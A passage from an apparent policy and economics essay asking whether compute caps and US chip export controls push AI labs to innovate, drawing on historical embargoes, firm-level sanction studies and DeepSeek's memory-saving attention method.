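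Pollution also differs from compute because a factory that emits less loses only the money it spent on cutting emissions, while a lab with fewer chips can do less useful work. And a pollution rule can be worth having even if it saves companies nothing, because people get cleaner air. Palmer and colleagues think environmental programmes should justify their costs this way. The claim that restrictions speed up AI has no such benefit to support it.

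In one respect, though, the AI argument requires less than the strong version. The restricted lab can end up worse off, as long as other labs gain more from its methods than it loses. Studies of regulated firms' profits mostly don't measure such gains to other firms.

### A proposal to cap AI computation

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) cite Porter and propose using his mechanism deliberately. They argue that chip controls gave Chinese developers such as DeepSeek a strong incentive to become efficient. They believe a much milder one could move the rest of the industry in the same direction, cut emissions and help smaller companies compete.

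Under their scheme, a public body would give free allowances each year to companies that use more than a set amount of compute to run AI models for customers. Each company's allowance would be

A = O × B × C,

where O is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for energy use per operation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can make for each company. A company that uses less energy per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left over to sell or save for later years. One that exceeded its allowance would have to buy more or pay a heavy penalty. Bornstein and Bedi want the allowances to be free so that companies don't move abroad to avoid the cost, which they call "AI leakage".

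They support the proposal with a small model. A company chooses how many operations x to perform. More operations reduce its model's error, which equals 1/x^k, but each one costs a. The company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b, the best choice falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, k describes how well a company turns compute into performance. When k = 1 and the allowance price is three times the cost of an operation, the company performs half as many operations and its error doubles. Because k never changes, the company can't discover a better method. Bornstein and Bedi have therefore proved that companies use less compute when it costs more, but not that they innovate.

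The allowance formula may even weaken the incentive to find better algorithms. If a company learned to answer the same questions with half the operations, O would halve, and the company's allowance would halve too once the regulator updated the figures. The scheme mainly rewards hardware that uses less energy per operation.

Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of the cap because they fear that limiting it would be "detrimental to state-of-the-art research". So even these advocates of Porter's mechanism don't expect a cap on training to speed up frontier research.

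### Raising the price of compute or refusing to sell it

A tradable cap makes compute more expensive, but a company can still get more by paying for it. If one lab has a promising use for extra compute and another has only a marginal one, the first can buy the second's allowances. Export controls rule out such a trade, because a Chinese lab that can't get a licence isn't allowed to buy a restricted chip at any price, however good its plans are. For the same reduction in total compute, refusing licences outright therefore probably slows progress more than a tradable cap does, at least if the labs willing to pay most also have the most useful plans.

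The best evidence that trading lowers the cost of meeting a cap comes from the American market in sulphur dioxide permits. Before it opened, analysts expected a permit for one ton to cost $300 to $600 or more in the first phase. According to Porter and van der Linde, the actual price was $170 to $250. Companies had found cheaper ways to comply than analysts expected, but permits still had a substantial price, so cutting another ton still cost companies money.

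Firms may also innovate less if they expect the government to respond to their success with stricter rules, as McCain warned in 1978 (cited in Jaffe and Palmer). Chinese labs have some reason to expect this, since the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough. Companies would have less reason to worry about this if a government published its caps years in advance and kept to them.

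## What did earlier technology embargoes and supply cut-offs lead to?

Embargoes and wars can cut a country off from a product almost completely. That is closer to what US chip controls do to Chinese labs than pollution rules are, since those make production more expensive. To judge whether such measures backfire, it is fairer to choose cases by the restriction, whatever came of it, than to choose those where a famous invention followed, as people who expect a backfire usually do. The relevant questions in each case are what the country lost, what it built instead, how long that took, whether the result matched the best in the world, and whether anyone else used it.

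Economists have studied three supply cut-offs closely enough to separate their effects from other changes at the time. They compared regions, technologies or industries that a cut-off affected strongly with those it affected less.

### French cotton mills during the Napoleonic Wars

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the late 18th century, and France was slow to follow. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin many threads at once, while Britain had 18,000. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French agents obtained machines and recruited British mechanics anyway, but few French workers had the practical experience to run a mill well, and competition from British yarn gave them little chance to gain it.

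War then made British yarn expensive. Fighting disrupted trade through the North Sea ports from 1803, and in late 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. Smugglers kept bringing them in, but by longer routes. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) uses the fact that routes lengthened much more for northern France than for the south, which British goods could still reach through Spain and the Mediterranean. Northern mills therefore got more protection from British competition, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

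The number of mechanised spindles in the French Empire (each spindle twists one thread) rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. Most of the growth was in the north, while the south stagnated and mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Juhász found no similar pattern in wool spinning or leather, which depended less on trade with Britain.

The advantage outlasted the war. For every extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of protection, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France went from a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter, though tariffs still protected its mills at home. The published version of the study (Juhász 2018) also reports higher industrial output per person in these districts up to the second half of the century, but not later.

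This is strong evidence that a temporary cut-off can create a lasting industry, but not that it produces inventions. French mills used British technology, and the more protected districts did not switch to newer types of machine than the others. An infant-industry argument is an argument for protecting a new industry until it can compete. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier".

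France faced two restrictions with opposite effects. Britain's ban on exporting machines slowed French mills by depriving them of tools and skills, while Napoleon's blockade helped them grow by weakening their main competitor. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei now face a similar combination, since US rules keep out both advanced chipmaking equipment and Nvidia's best chips. Chinese AI labs, which buy chips, are more like French weavers, who had to pay more for yarn. Juhász does not estimate how much the weavers lost.

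### British inventors during the cotton famine

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the South, which had supplied about three quarters of Britain's raw cotton. British cotton production fell by up to half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Mills turned to India, but Indian cotton was dirty and its small seeds clung to the fibre. American saw gins, machines for removing the seeds, tended to cut up the Indian fibres.

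*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) covers British patents from 1855 to 1876 for 22 types of technology for preparing and spinning cotton. Three types were especially useful for Indian cotton: gins, machines that open up the compressed fibres, and devices that clean them. During the American Civil War, patents for these three roughly tripled relative to the other 19. Their share of the total rose from about 5 percent to over 15 percent, then fell back to 6 percent by 1867. The number of patents that owners considered valuable enough to renew after three years also increased.

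New machines soon followed. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer that had made no gins before the war, produced four successive designs in about four years. Hanlon estimates that spinners wasted 22 percent of Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 percent in 1866–68, compared with about 10 percent of other cotton.

Scarcity increased the rate of invention here rather than only changing its direction, but the increase was narrow and ended soon after the war. The total number of patents for preparing and spinning cotton rose, so inventors can't simply have abandoned other spinning machines to work on Indian cotton. Patents for weaving did not increase, and neither did patents in the rest of the economy.

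Inventors concentrated on making a poor substitute work better because mills were now buying so much of it, which is the market size effect in Acemoglu's theory. Chinese engineers could respond similarly to a shortage of Nvidia chips by writing better software for Huawei's chips. That software would do little for labs that use Nvidia's.

### Manufacturers after China's rare-earth cuts

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in products such as magnets, batteries and catalysts. In 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, and that September it halted shipments during a dispute with Japan. Prices rose between 10-fold and 45-fold. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

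Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, used a language model to find patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them, and to match each one to an industry. They then compared how industries changed after China's 2010 export cuts, depending on how much they relied on rare earths that are hard to replace. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more reliant on them had about 7 percent more of these patents after the cuts, and its annual export growth was 0.35 percentage points higher. The Korean company Daesung Electric, for instance, applied for a patent on a sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet, and gave the price rise as a reason. Alfaro and colleagues found no clear effect on patents or exports in China, where rare earths stayed plentiful.

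The pattern fits Acemoglu's condition. When rare earths are scarce, a method that saves them becomes more valuable to a carmaker that can't easily replace them with something else. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that rare earths are hard to replace in transport equipment and metals but easier in textiles. Their model predicts that a shortage would shift innovation in textiles towards making labour more productive.

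The faster export growth is relative to other industries in the same country, so it doesn't show that China's restrictions left other countries better off. An industry can outgrow the others while the whole economy shrinks. To estimate the overall effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade. In the model, the restrictions lower GDP outside China by 0.041 to 0.076 percent if technology stays fixed, and by 0.013 to 0.029 percent if firms can innovate. Innovation therefore makes up for roughly two thirds of the loss.

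Matching the model to the patent data also requires assuming that one firm's innovation holds back its competitors', perhaps because researchers are in limited supply. If so, some of the work on rare earths displaced other research. Compute is also a far larger expense for an AI lab than rare earths are for most manufacturers, so a lab that loses compute has a much larger loss to make up for.

### Soviet copies of IBM's computers

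During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited sales of strategic technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. The Soviet Union made its own computers, but most were unreliable, and a program written for one model usually did not run on another. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to develop a compatible series, called Ryad, by copying IBM's System/360. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a senior official leaked the decision around 1964, although the official history dates the decision to December 1969.

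The embargo was probably only part of the reason. According to Cappiello, the Soviet Union could then buy licences for advanced foreign technology for the first time, and a 1967 resolution made imported computers part of its plans. Copying a proven design was also expected to save money and let Soviet users run IBM's large stock of software. Some in the Soviet Union strongly opposed the decision because they found copying degrading.

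Soviet planners meant to start series production of Ryad computers in 1970, but the programme was at least three years late, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). They apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. One model, the ES-1030, cost about $1.2 million, five times as much as its IBM counterpart. All Ryad computers needed integrated circuits, which Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing in 1967, so engineers had to develop the computers and their components at the same time. They used a good deal of Western machinery, which the Soviet Union had obtained despite CoCom.

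The Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of these computers. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) described them as backward by Western and Japanese standards but still technologically and economically important. Meanwhile IBM kept improving its own machines. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the bloc about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s.

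Some of the engineering was original. The East German ES-1040, for example, combined features that no single IBM model had. But adopting IBM's architecture committed the bloc to following IBM's later designs, and Western companies had little to gain from late and expensive copies. The case also shows a weakness in the idea that necessity leads to invention. When a restricted country can find out how the leader solved a problem, copying the solution is often cheaper than inventing a new one.

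### Supercomputers in India and China

In the 1980s the US government refused to let India buy the Cray supercomputer it wanted, partly because it feared that India would use the machine for nuclear weapons research. In response, India founded a government computing centre, C-DAC, in 1988, which completed the PARAM 8000 three years later. The machine linked many small processors that worked in parallel, and European companies were already building similar computers. C-DAC built it quickly and fairly cheaply, and a few PARAMs went to buyers abroad, but it was slower than the best American machines of 1991. India also depended on foreign technology for the processors, which came from the British company Inmos.

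China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer is a more impressive example. In 2015 the US government put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List and stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China, took first place and held it for two years. It ran the standard ranking test at 93 petaflops (93,000 trillion calculations per second), nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed.

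The ban is unlikely to have caused this, because engineers can't design a new processor and build a supercomputer around it in little more than a year. Work on the Sunway processors had begun about a decade earlier, and a smaller Sunway supercomputer was already running in 2011. The centre in Wuxi that housed TaihuLight was also not among the four organisations on the list. At most, the ban may have brought the project more money and attention.

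Tianhe-2 is a better test, because the ban directly stopped its upgrade. Its builders designed a Chinese accelerator to replace Intel's, and the upgraded machine ranked fourth in 2018, at 61 petaflops, but the upgrade was about three years late. Neither Chinese processor came into wide use abroad.

### Satellites without American parts

Export controls can also affect suppliers in countries they don't target. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial communications satellites as weapons for export purposes. European companies then needed US permission to launch satellites containing controlled American parts on Chinese rockets, and could not expect to get it. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, designed satellites without such parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. American manufacturers complained for years that they were losing customers because of the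 rules, and the United States relaxed most of them in 2014.

The controls therefore created competitors for American suppliers. But the European engineers mostly found replacements for existing parts, which cost money and did little to improve satellites.

### What helped the replacements succeed

| Cut-off | Time to a replacement | Compared with the world's best | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
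| British yarn to France, 1803–13 | Under ten years | Behind, but good enough to export | Britain already had the technology |
| American cotton to Britain, 1861–65 | One to four years | New machines | Probably in India, where workers ginned the cotton |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010–15 | A few years | New methods | Manufacturers in many countries |
| Western computers to the Soviet bloc | Five years or more | About seven years behind, then further | Mostly within the bloc |
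| Cray supercomputer to India | About three years | Behind | A few sales abroad |
| Intel chips to Tianhe-2, 2015 | About three years | Fourth place | Little or none |
| American satellite parts, 1999–2014 | About eight years | Roughly equal | Satellite operators, including Chinese ones |

Existing skills seem to matter most in how an industry responds to a cut-off. France's cotton industry had been much like Britain's before mechanisation, and Juhász warns that protection can be "an extremely blunt tool" where such conditions are missing. Britain's machine makers already led the world when American cotton stopped arriving. Soviet engineers, by contrast, were trying to copy a computer whose components Soviet industry could not yet mass-produce.

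State money made less difference than one might expect. Napoleon disliked the cotton industry because it relied on imports, and his army wore wool. The British government hardly intervened in the cotton famine. The Soviet state backed Ryad for years and still fell behind. State money can also make firms look more successful than their technology warrants. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that Russian firms under sanctions after 2014 did better because of government subsidies.

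A large market helps new producers cover their costs, but only if customers want the product. The CIA expected many Soviet customers to resist buying Ryads, since one model, the ES-1030, cost three times as much as an older Soviet computer that met their needs. French mills, by contrast, could sell to customers across the Empire who had lost access to cheap British yarn.

Innovation also depends on how long people expect a shortage to last. Many in Britain thought that the end of slavery would permanently reduce American cotton supplies, which gave inventors a reason to invest in machines for Indian cotton. New rare-earth patents fell sharply after China lifted its quotas. A country that needs ten years to build a chip industry has to expect the restriction, or the threat of another, to last at least that long. But there are too few cases to tell how much each of these conditions contributed.

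### Why famous successes are misleading

Germany could make ammonia from nitrogen in the air before the First World War, although its wartime production is often given as an example of invention under blockade. Fritz Haber demonstrated the process in 1909, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory in 1913. During the war, the British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives and fertiliser, so Germany built more factories to make ammonia instead. As with TaihuLight, people assume that the restriction caused the success because they remember the two together.

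People who argue that restrictions lead to innovation also forget the restrictions that no great invention followed. Suppose three of thirty countries under embargo build something world-class. If three of thirty similar countries without embargoes would have done the same, the embargoes made no difference, yet a list of successes under embargo would still have three names on it. Liu and colleagues cite studies that found lower profits at Iranian firms under sanctions and falling output in North Korea. Those sanctions went far beyond technology, but people who make this argument rarely mention them.

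The cases in this section are not a random sample. PARAM and TaihuLight are well known because they worked. Juhász, Hanlon, and Alfaro and colleagues needed large, sudden shocks with good records to study, and smaller restrictions may have had no visible effect on innovation.

### Which cases moved the frontier

Only the cotton famine and the rare-earth shortage clearly led to technology that was new to the world. In both cases, many of those who lost the input already led their field: British machine makers in the 1860s, and Japanese, European and American manufacturers after 2010. TaihuLight set a world record, but it probably would have done so without the ban. In the other cases, the restricted country mostly built its own version of existing technology.

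Chinese AI labs are much closer to the frontier than the builders of Ryad were, so the Soviet case may understate what these labs can invent. A compute cap on the leading labs would be more like the cotton famine, because it would take an input away from some of the world's best inventors. In the 1860s, inventors began to respond within a year, and their new machines cut the waste from Indian cotton by a fifth to a third, but British mills did not return to full production until the American Civil War ended.

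## Did Chinese firms innovate more after US export controls?

Economic studies of how US export controls affected innovation at Chinese firms have produced conflicting results. Firms that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 filed more patents and apparently spent more on research. Among companies that the United States later put on the Entity List, some studies find more innovation, some find less, and one finds no clear change in research spending. The results are more consistent for Chinese firms that could replace American suppliers, which mostly gained.

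Before-and-after figures can't show whether the controls made Chinese firms innovate more. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei's research and development spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. The US added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, and the company's spending growth slowed from about 19 percent a year between 2015 and 2018 to 12 percent a year between 2018 and 2022. Without the sanctions, Huawei might have spent even more, or it might have felt less need to.

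Economists estimate the effect of the controls with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar, unaffected firms from the change at affected firms over the same years. If patents grew by 50 percent at the affected firms and by 30 percent at the others, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. The method works only if patents would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the controls.

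### Importers of goods controlled in 2007

In June 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses, under what became known as the China Rule. American companies needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Exporters often couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties, and many avoided doubtful sales.

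BIS had planned to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so sellers elsewhere replaced only part of the loss. The same firms increased their research spending by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and the number of inventors named on them by 30.4 percent. They filed more patents both on subjects related to the controlled goods and on other subjects, so they were doing more than building replacements.

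The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. This fits the weak version of Porter's hypothesis but not the strong one, which predicts higher profits.

The two groups of goods may have differed from the start. BIS chose which goods to control mainly by their military usefulness, and also considered whether other countries sold them. If Chinese research on military technology was about to grow faster anyway, the study's estimates would overstate the rule's effect. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' research and patenting had diverged before 2007, which makes this less likely. When they matched each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, industry and research record, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that patenting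 rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that research spending did.

### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts named companies rather than particular goods. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) compared Chinese companies that the United States listed between 2013 and 2019 with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 percent. The reduction was 14.0 percent when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, a rough sign of quality.

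This decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After listing, they worked with fewer American inventors. Companies without American collaborators did not file fewer patents, and there are signs that they filed more. Listing also did less harm to companies that already had many patents and to those in sectors where China was close to the American level.

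Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, likewise report that sanctions reduced profits and innovation at the companies they targeted. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent on average over five years. They found no significant effect on measures of solvency, but their method could hardly have detected bankruptcies because it required at least three years of financial data after listing. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list had enough data to study.

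Hayakawa and Yang studied publicly traded companies that came under sanctions between 2018 and 2022. They found no significant change in research spending, while total assets fell by about 6 percent and government subsidies rose by about 23 percent. Their data did not include Huawei because it isn't publicly traded.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary paper from Peking University, is more positive. It reports that companies on the list spent more on research and filed more patents, especially invention patents, which usually require more novelty than China's other patent types.

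| Study | Affected firms | Comparison firms | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the rule | Up 49% | Up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies sanctioned in 2013–2019 | Same sector, similar patent record | – | Down 10% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies sanctioned in 2018–2022 | Similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No clear change | – |
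| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Publicly traded companies sanctioned by the end of 2023 | Other publicly traded companies | Up | Up |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the answer is that a ban on some goods does less damage than a ban on dealing with a company. A firm that can't buy one type of component still has its other suppliers, its customers and its reputation. A company on the Entity List can buy almost nothing covered by US export rules without a licence, which the US government usually refuses. Albertson and colleagues suggest that revenue fell because products got worse, because companies couldn't fill orders or because customers took the listing as a sign of risk. Lower sales also make each product improvement worth less, which is known as the market size effect. So sanctions can give engineers a reason to replace American parts while taking away the sales that would have paid for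 the work.

A firm that loses access to a component can invent a substitute, but losing research collaborators makes inventing harder. This may also be why importers filed more patents after 2007, while companies with American collaborators filed fewer after they were listed. The Entity List may not have caused all the lost collaborations, because the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, also discouraged joint research. Cao and colleagues adjust for changes that affected a whole sector, but the campaign probably affected companies with American collaborators more than others in their sector.

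Some of the disagreement comes from how economists measure research. Hayakawa and Yang review several studies from 2024 that found more innovation at companies on the Entity List. Some of these studies measured research spending as a share of total assets, which can rise just because assets fall. Suppose a company has assets of 100 million yuan and spends 5 million on research. If its assets fall to 94 million and its spending stays the same, research rises from 5 percent of assets to 5.3 percent. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that falling assets explain the earlier results, but their own finding on assets was not statistically significant when they used a different estimation method.

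Liu, Ruan and Zheng measure the increase in yuan rather than as a percentage, which may also overstate the effect of sanctions. On average, the sanctioned companies in their data spent 684 million yuan on research and the others 199 million. If both groups had raised spending by 30 percent, the sanctioned companies would have added 205 million and the others 60 million. A simple comparison would then show an effect of 145 million yuan even if sanctions had made no difference. The paper's estimates are 195 million and 248 million, so ordinary growth at large companies could account for much of the increase.

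Subsidies also make it harder to isolate the effect of sanctions. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies rose significantly at companies whose licence applications the United States normally refuses, but not at those it judges case by case. The second group stockpiled goods instead, perhaps because they expected tighter rules. If research spending stayed level only because the Chinese government paid for some of it, sanctions on their own would have reduced it. An increase in research under sanctions can also be a response to public money, in which case it is weak evidence that scarcity makes engineers more inventive.

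The estimates also depend on which firms are used for comparison. The US government picks companies because they are technologically advanced, so they tend to innovate more than others even without sanctions. In Liu, Ruan and Zheng's data, sanctioned companies filed an average of 32 patents a year, compared with 16 for other companies. Their main patent estimates adjust for industry and year but not for each company's own earlier record, so some of the increase they attribute to sanctions may be a gap that already existed. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by matching companies with similar patent records and following each one over time, which makes their result on patents more credible.

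Even studies with good matching can miss an effect. Hayakawa and Yang count all publicly traded companies in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, including some that the controls may barely affect, and follow them for only about a year after the first year of sanctions. Both choices make it harder to detect a change. And if every technology company in China does more research because it fears being sanctioned next, research rises equally in the sanctioned and comparison groups, and the estimated effect is zero. The October 2022 chip controls covered the whole country, so such a national response may well be the most important one, and none of these methods can measure it.

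The evidence suggests that sanctioned companies shrank but mostly protected their research budgets, and that those with American collaborators produced fewer patents. It does not support a general claim that sanctions make their targets more innovative. The evidence that restrictions spur innovation is stronger for controls on particular goods, where the affected firms kept most of their business.

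### Chinese firms that replaced American suppliers

Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the goods controlled in 2007, who faced less American competition after the controls, increased their patent applications related to those goods by 361 percent, with no significant change in their other patents. The percentage is large because they had filed so few before. Applications rose from about two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine.

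The data on who supplied whom come from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some firms may have become suppliers by then because they had developed a good substitute. In that case, the study would include the successful innovators but leave out many firms that tried and failed, which would exaggerate the effect.

Two other studies also found gains among firms upstream of those sanctioned. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to identify upstream fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields build on, and found that Chinese firms in these fields filed modestly more patents. Han and colleagues found that upstream firms became more productive and did more original research. Both studies found losses among downstream firms, which build on the sanctioned companies' technology. In AI, a Chinese firm that makes materials or design software for chips is upstream of a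 sanctioned chip designer such as Huawei, while a lab that trains models on Huawei's chips is downstream. Controls could therefore stimulate research at the materials or software firm and hold it back at the lab.

Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu, Ruan and Zheng calculate that shares in suppliers of sanctioned companies rose by about 3.5 percent, after adjusting for market movements, in the days around the announcement. Other firms in the suppliers' industries later did more research and filed more patents. The paper's abstract reports that the suppliers themselves also filed more patents, but its results section reports that they filed fewer. Liu, Ruan and Zheng suggest that the suppliers innovated less because they no longer faced leading foreign competitors. This could happen in any protected market, but the inconsistency makes it hard to rely on either result.

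### What patents can show about capability

A patent shows that a patent office judged an invention new enough to protect and that the applicant thought legal protection was worth paying for. The invention may still work poorly, cost too much to manufacture, or be no better than what foreign companies already sell.

Firms also file patents for reasons that have little to do with better technology, such as blocking a competitor. Hayakawa and Yang cite evidence that China's makers of computers and telecommunications equipment did a lot of this strategic patenting between 2007 and 2011. Those are the years just after the China Rule, and electrical equipment was one of the two largest categories of goods it controlled. Some of the increase that Liu and colleagues found could therefore come from strategic filing. Their matched comparison, which accounts for industry, should reduce this problem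 but may not eliminate it.

Simple copying is a less likely explanation, because Chinese law does not allow patents on technology already public abroad, and Liu and colleagues found that granted invention patents rose too. But an engineer can earn a patent by designing a new valve that does the same job as an existing American one. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern across the economy, which they call "reinventing the wheel". Chinese firms in sectors with weaker links to American technology filed more patents but were less profitable and less productive.

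Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones, but older patents have had longer to collect them, and citation practices differ between fields and patent offices. Cao and colleagues therefore counted only citations from the first three years and divided them by the average for similar patents. This correction is reasonable, but sanctions can also affect citations directly. If American inventors stop working with a sanctioned company, they may cite it less even if its inventions are just as good as before.

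Patent counts can also fall without any loss of ability to innovate. Cao and colleagues point out that a company that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to patent there. It may also move its inventions to a new affiliate that is not on the list. Albertson and colleagues could not observe such moves in their financial data, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to related companies.

Patents are a particularly poor measure of innovation at AI labs, which tend to publish their training methods in papers or keep them secret. A company could halve the compute needed to train a model without filing a patent.

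### Losses at American suppliers

Export controls also make American companies lose customers, which matters more as controls spread. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau.

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Around the time of the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent after adjusting for market movements, which reduced market value by $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. These losses reflect what investors expected the controls to cost over all future years, not in a single year. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell compared with similar companies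 that exported to China, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

The suppliers also lost business that the controls still allowed. An earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), estimates that they ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not targets and started 60 to 68 percent fewer with new Chinese customers. They may have feared that these buyers would pass restricted goods on. The suppliers did not make up for the loss within three years by finding new customers at home or in friendly countries. The sanctioned Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

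It is less clear how much research the American suppliers gave up. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the suppliers' patents lost value and received fewer citations. But they measured value by the rise in a company's share price when it receives a patent, so a patent can lose value because the market for the product is smaller, even if the invention is just as good. Cao and colleagues found no significant overall change in patenting among American firms in sanctioned fields, although those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents.

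The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, tried to put a number on the lost research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American chipmakers lost some or all of their sales in China. In 2024 these sales came to about $77 billion, and the industry spent 17.7 percent of its total revenue on research. ITIF's calculation is

lost research = s × r × $77 billion,

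where s is the share of Chinese sales that disappears and r is the fraction of each lost dollar that would have gone to research. ITIF sets r at 0.177. If all Chinese sales disappear, research falls by nearly $14 billion a year, about a quarter of what the industry spends. In a scenario meant to represent the Entity List, chipmakers lose 10 percent of their Chinese sales, and research falls by a little over $1 billion.

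These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. ITIF did not estimate the 10 percent from what happened after companies were added to the list, and it treats a complete loss of the Chinese market as hypothetical. The value of r is also uncertain. ITIF says that companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls, so it considers its assumption of a constant share cautious. But Huawei spent a larger share of its revenue on research after it lost sales, and Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned companies kept their research spending roughly level. If American chipmakers similarly protected their research, cutting it by only 5 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, losing the whole Chinese market would reduce research by less than $4 billion.

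ITIF also assumes that American companies find no other buyers for the chips they would have sold in China. The New York Fed results support this for a typical supplier, but the sales data behind them end in 2022 or 2023, before most of the boom in AI chips. A company with more orders than it can fill could sell the same chips to someone else and lose much less.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate over whether controls erode America's lead, responds to the New York Fed argument by saying that lost sales matter less than America's relative position. On this view, the greater danger is that China gets equivalent technology from other countries, reaches the frontier sooner and then displaces American products. That is a reasonable way to judge America's lead, but global progress depends on how much useful research everyone does, including foreign companies that gain the sales American companies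 lose.

ITIF's model assigns all $77 billion of lost American sales to other chipmakers, including $21 billion to South Korean companies and $9 billion to Chinese ones. If these companies spent the same 17.7 percent of sales on research, global research spending would not fall. If they spent half that share, it would fall by about $7 billion. Albertson and colleagues cite a study that found American chip companies spent nearly twice as large a share of sales on research as Chinese ones in 2018, so a shift of sales to Chinese companies would probably reduce the total. It would also move money from companies at the frontier to companies trying to catch up, and some of their research would repeat work that others had already done.

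## Did the chip shortage cause the efficiency methods of Chinese AI labs?

Chinese AI labs describe many of their methods in technical papers, which are better evidence of what they invented than patents are. The papers support a limited version of the claim that scarcity led to innovation. US rules changed how DeepSeek's engineers trained models on the weakened chips they could buy. But the methods that save the most compute mostly refine older ideas, and any lab that watches its costs would want them.

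### Storing less for each token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each new token using a calculation called attention, which draws on the earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers used to calculate how relevant it is, and a value, a list of numbers that carries its content. The computer stores the keys and values in memory, in a key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them. With long texts, the cache becomes so big that the chip spends more time fetching numbers than calculating with them.

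DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary in place of the keys and values. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formulas for V2's successor. From the numbers h that represent a token, the model calculates a summary c, and it can later rebuild the keys k and values v from c:

c = D × h, k = U₁ × c, v = U₂ × c.

D, U₁ and U₂ are tables of numbers that the model learns during training, so it also learns which information it can do without. The model stores only c and a small extra key that records the token's position.

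Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 stores about 9 gigabytes and Llama about 66.

### Using a small part of the model at a time

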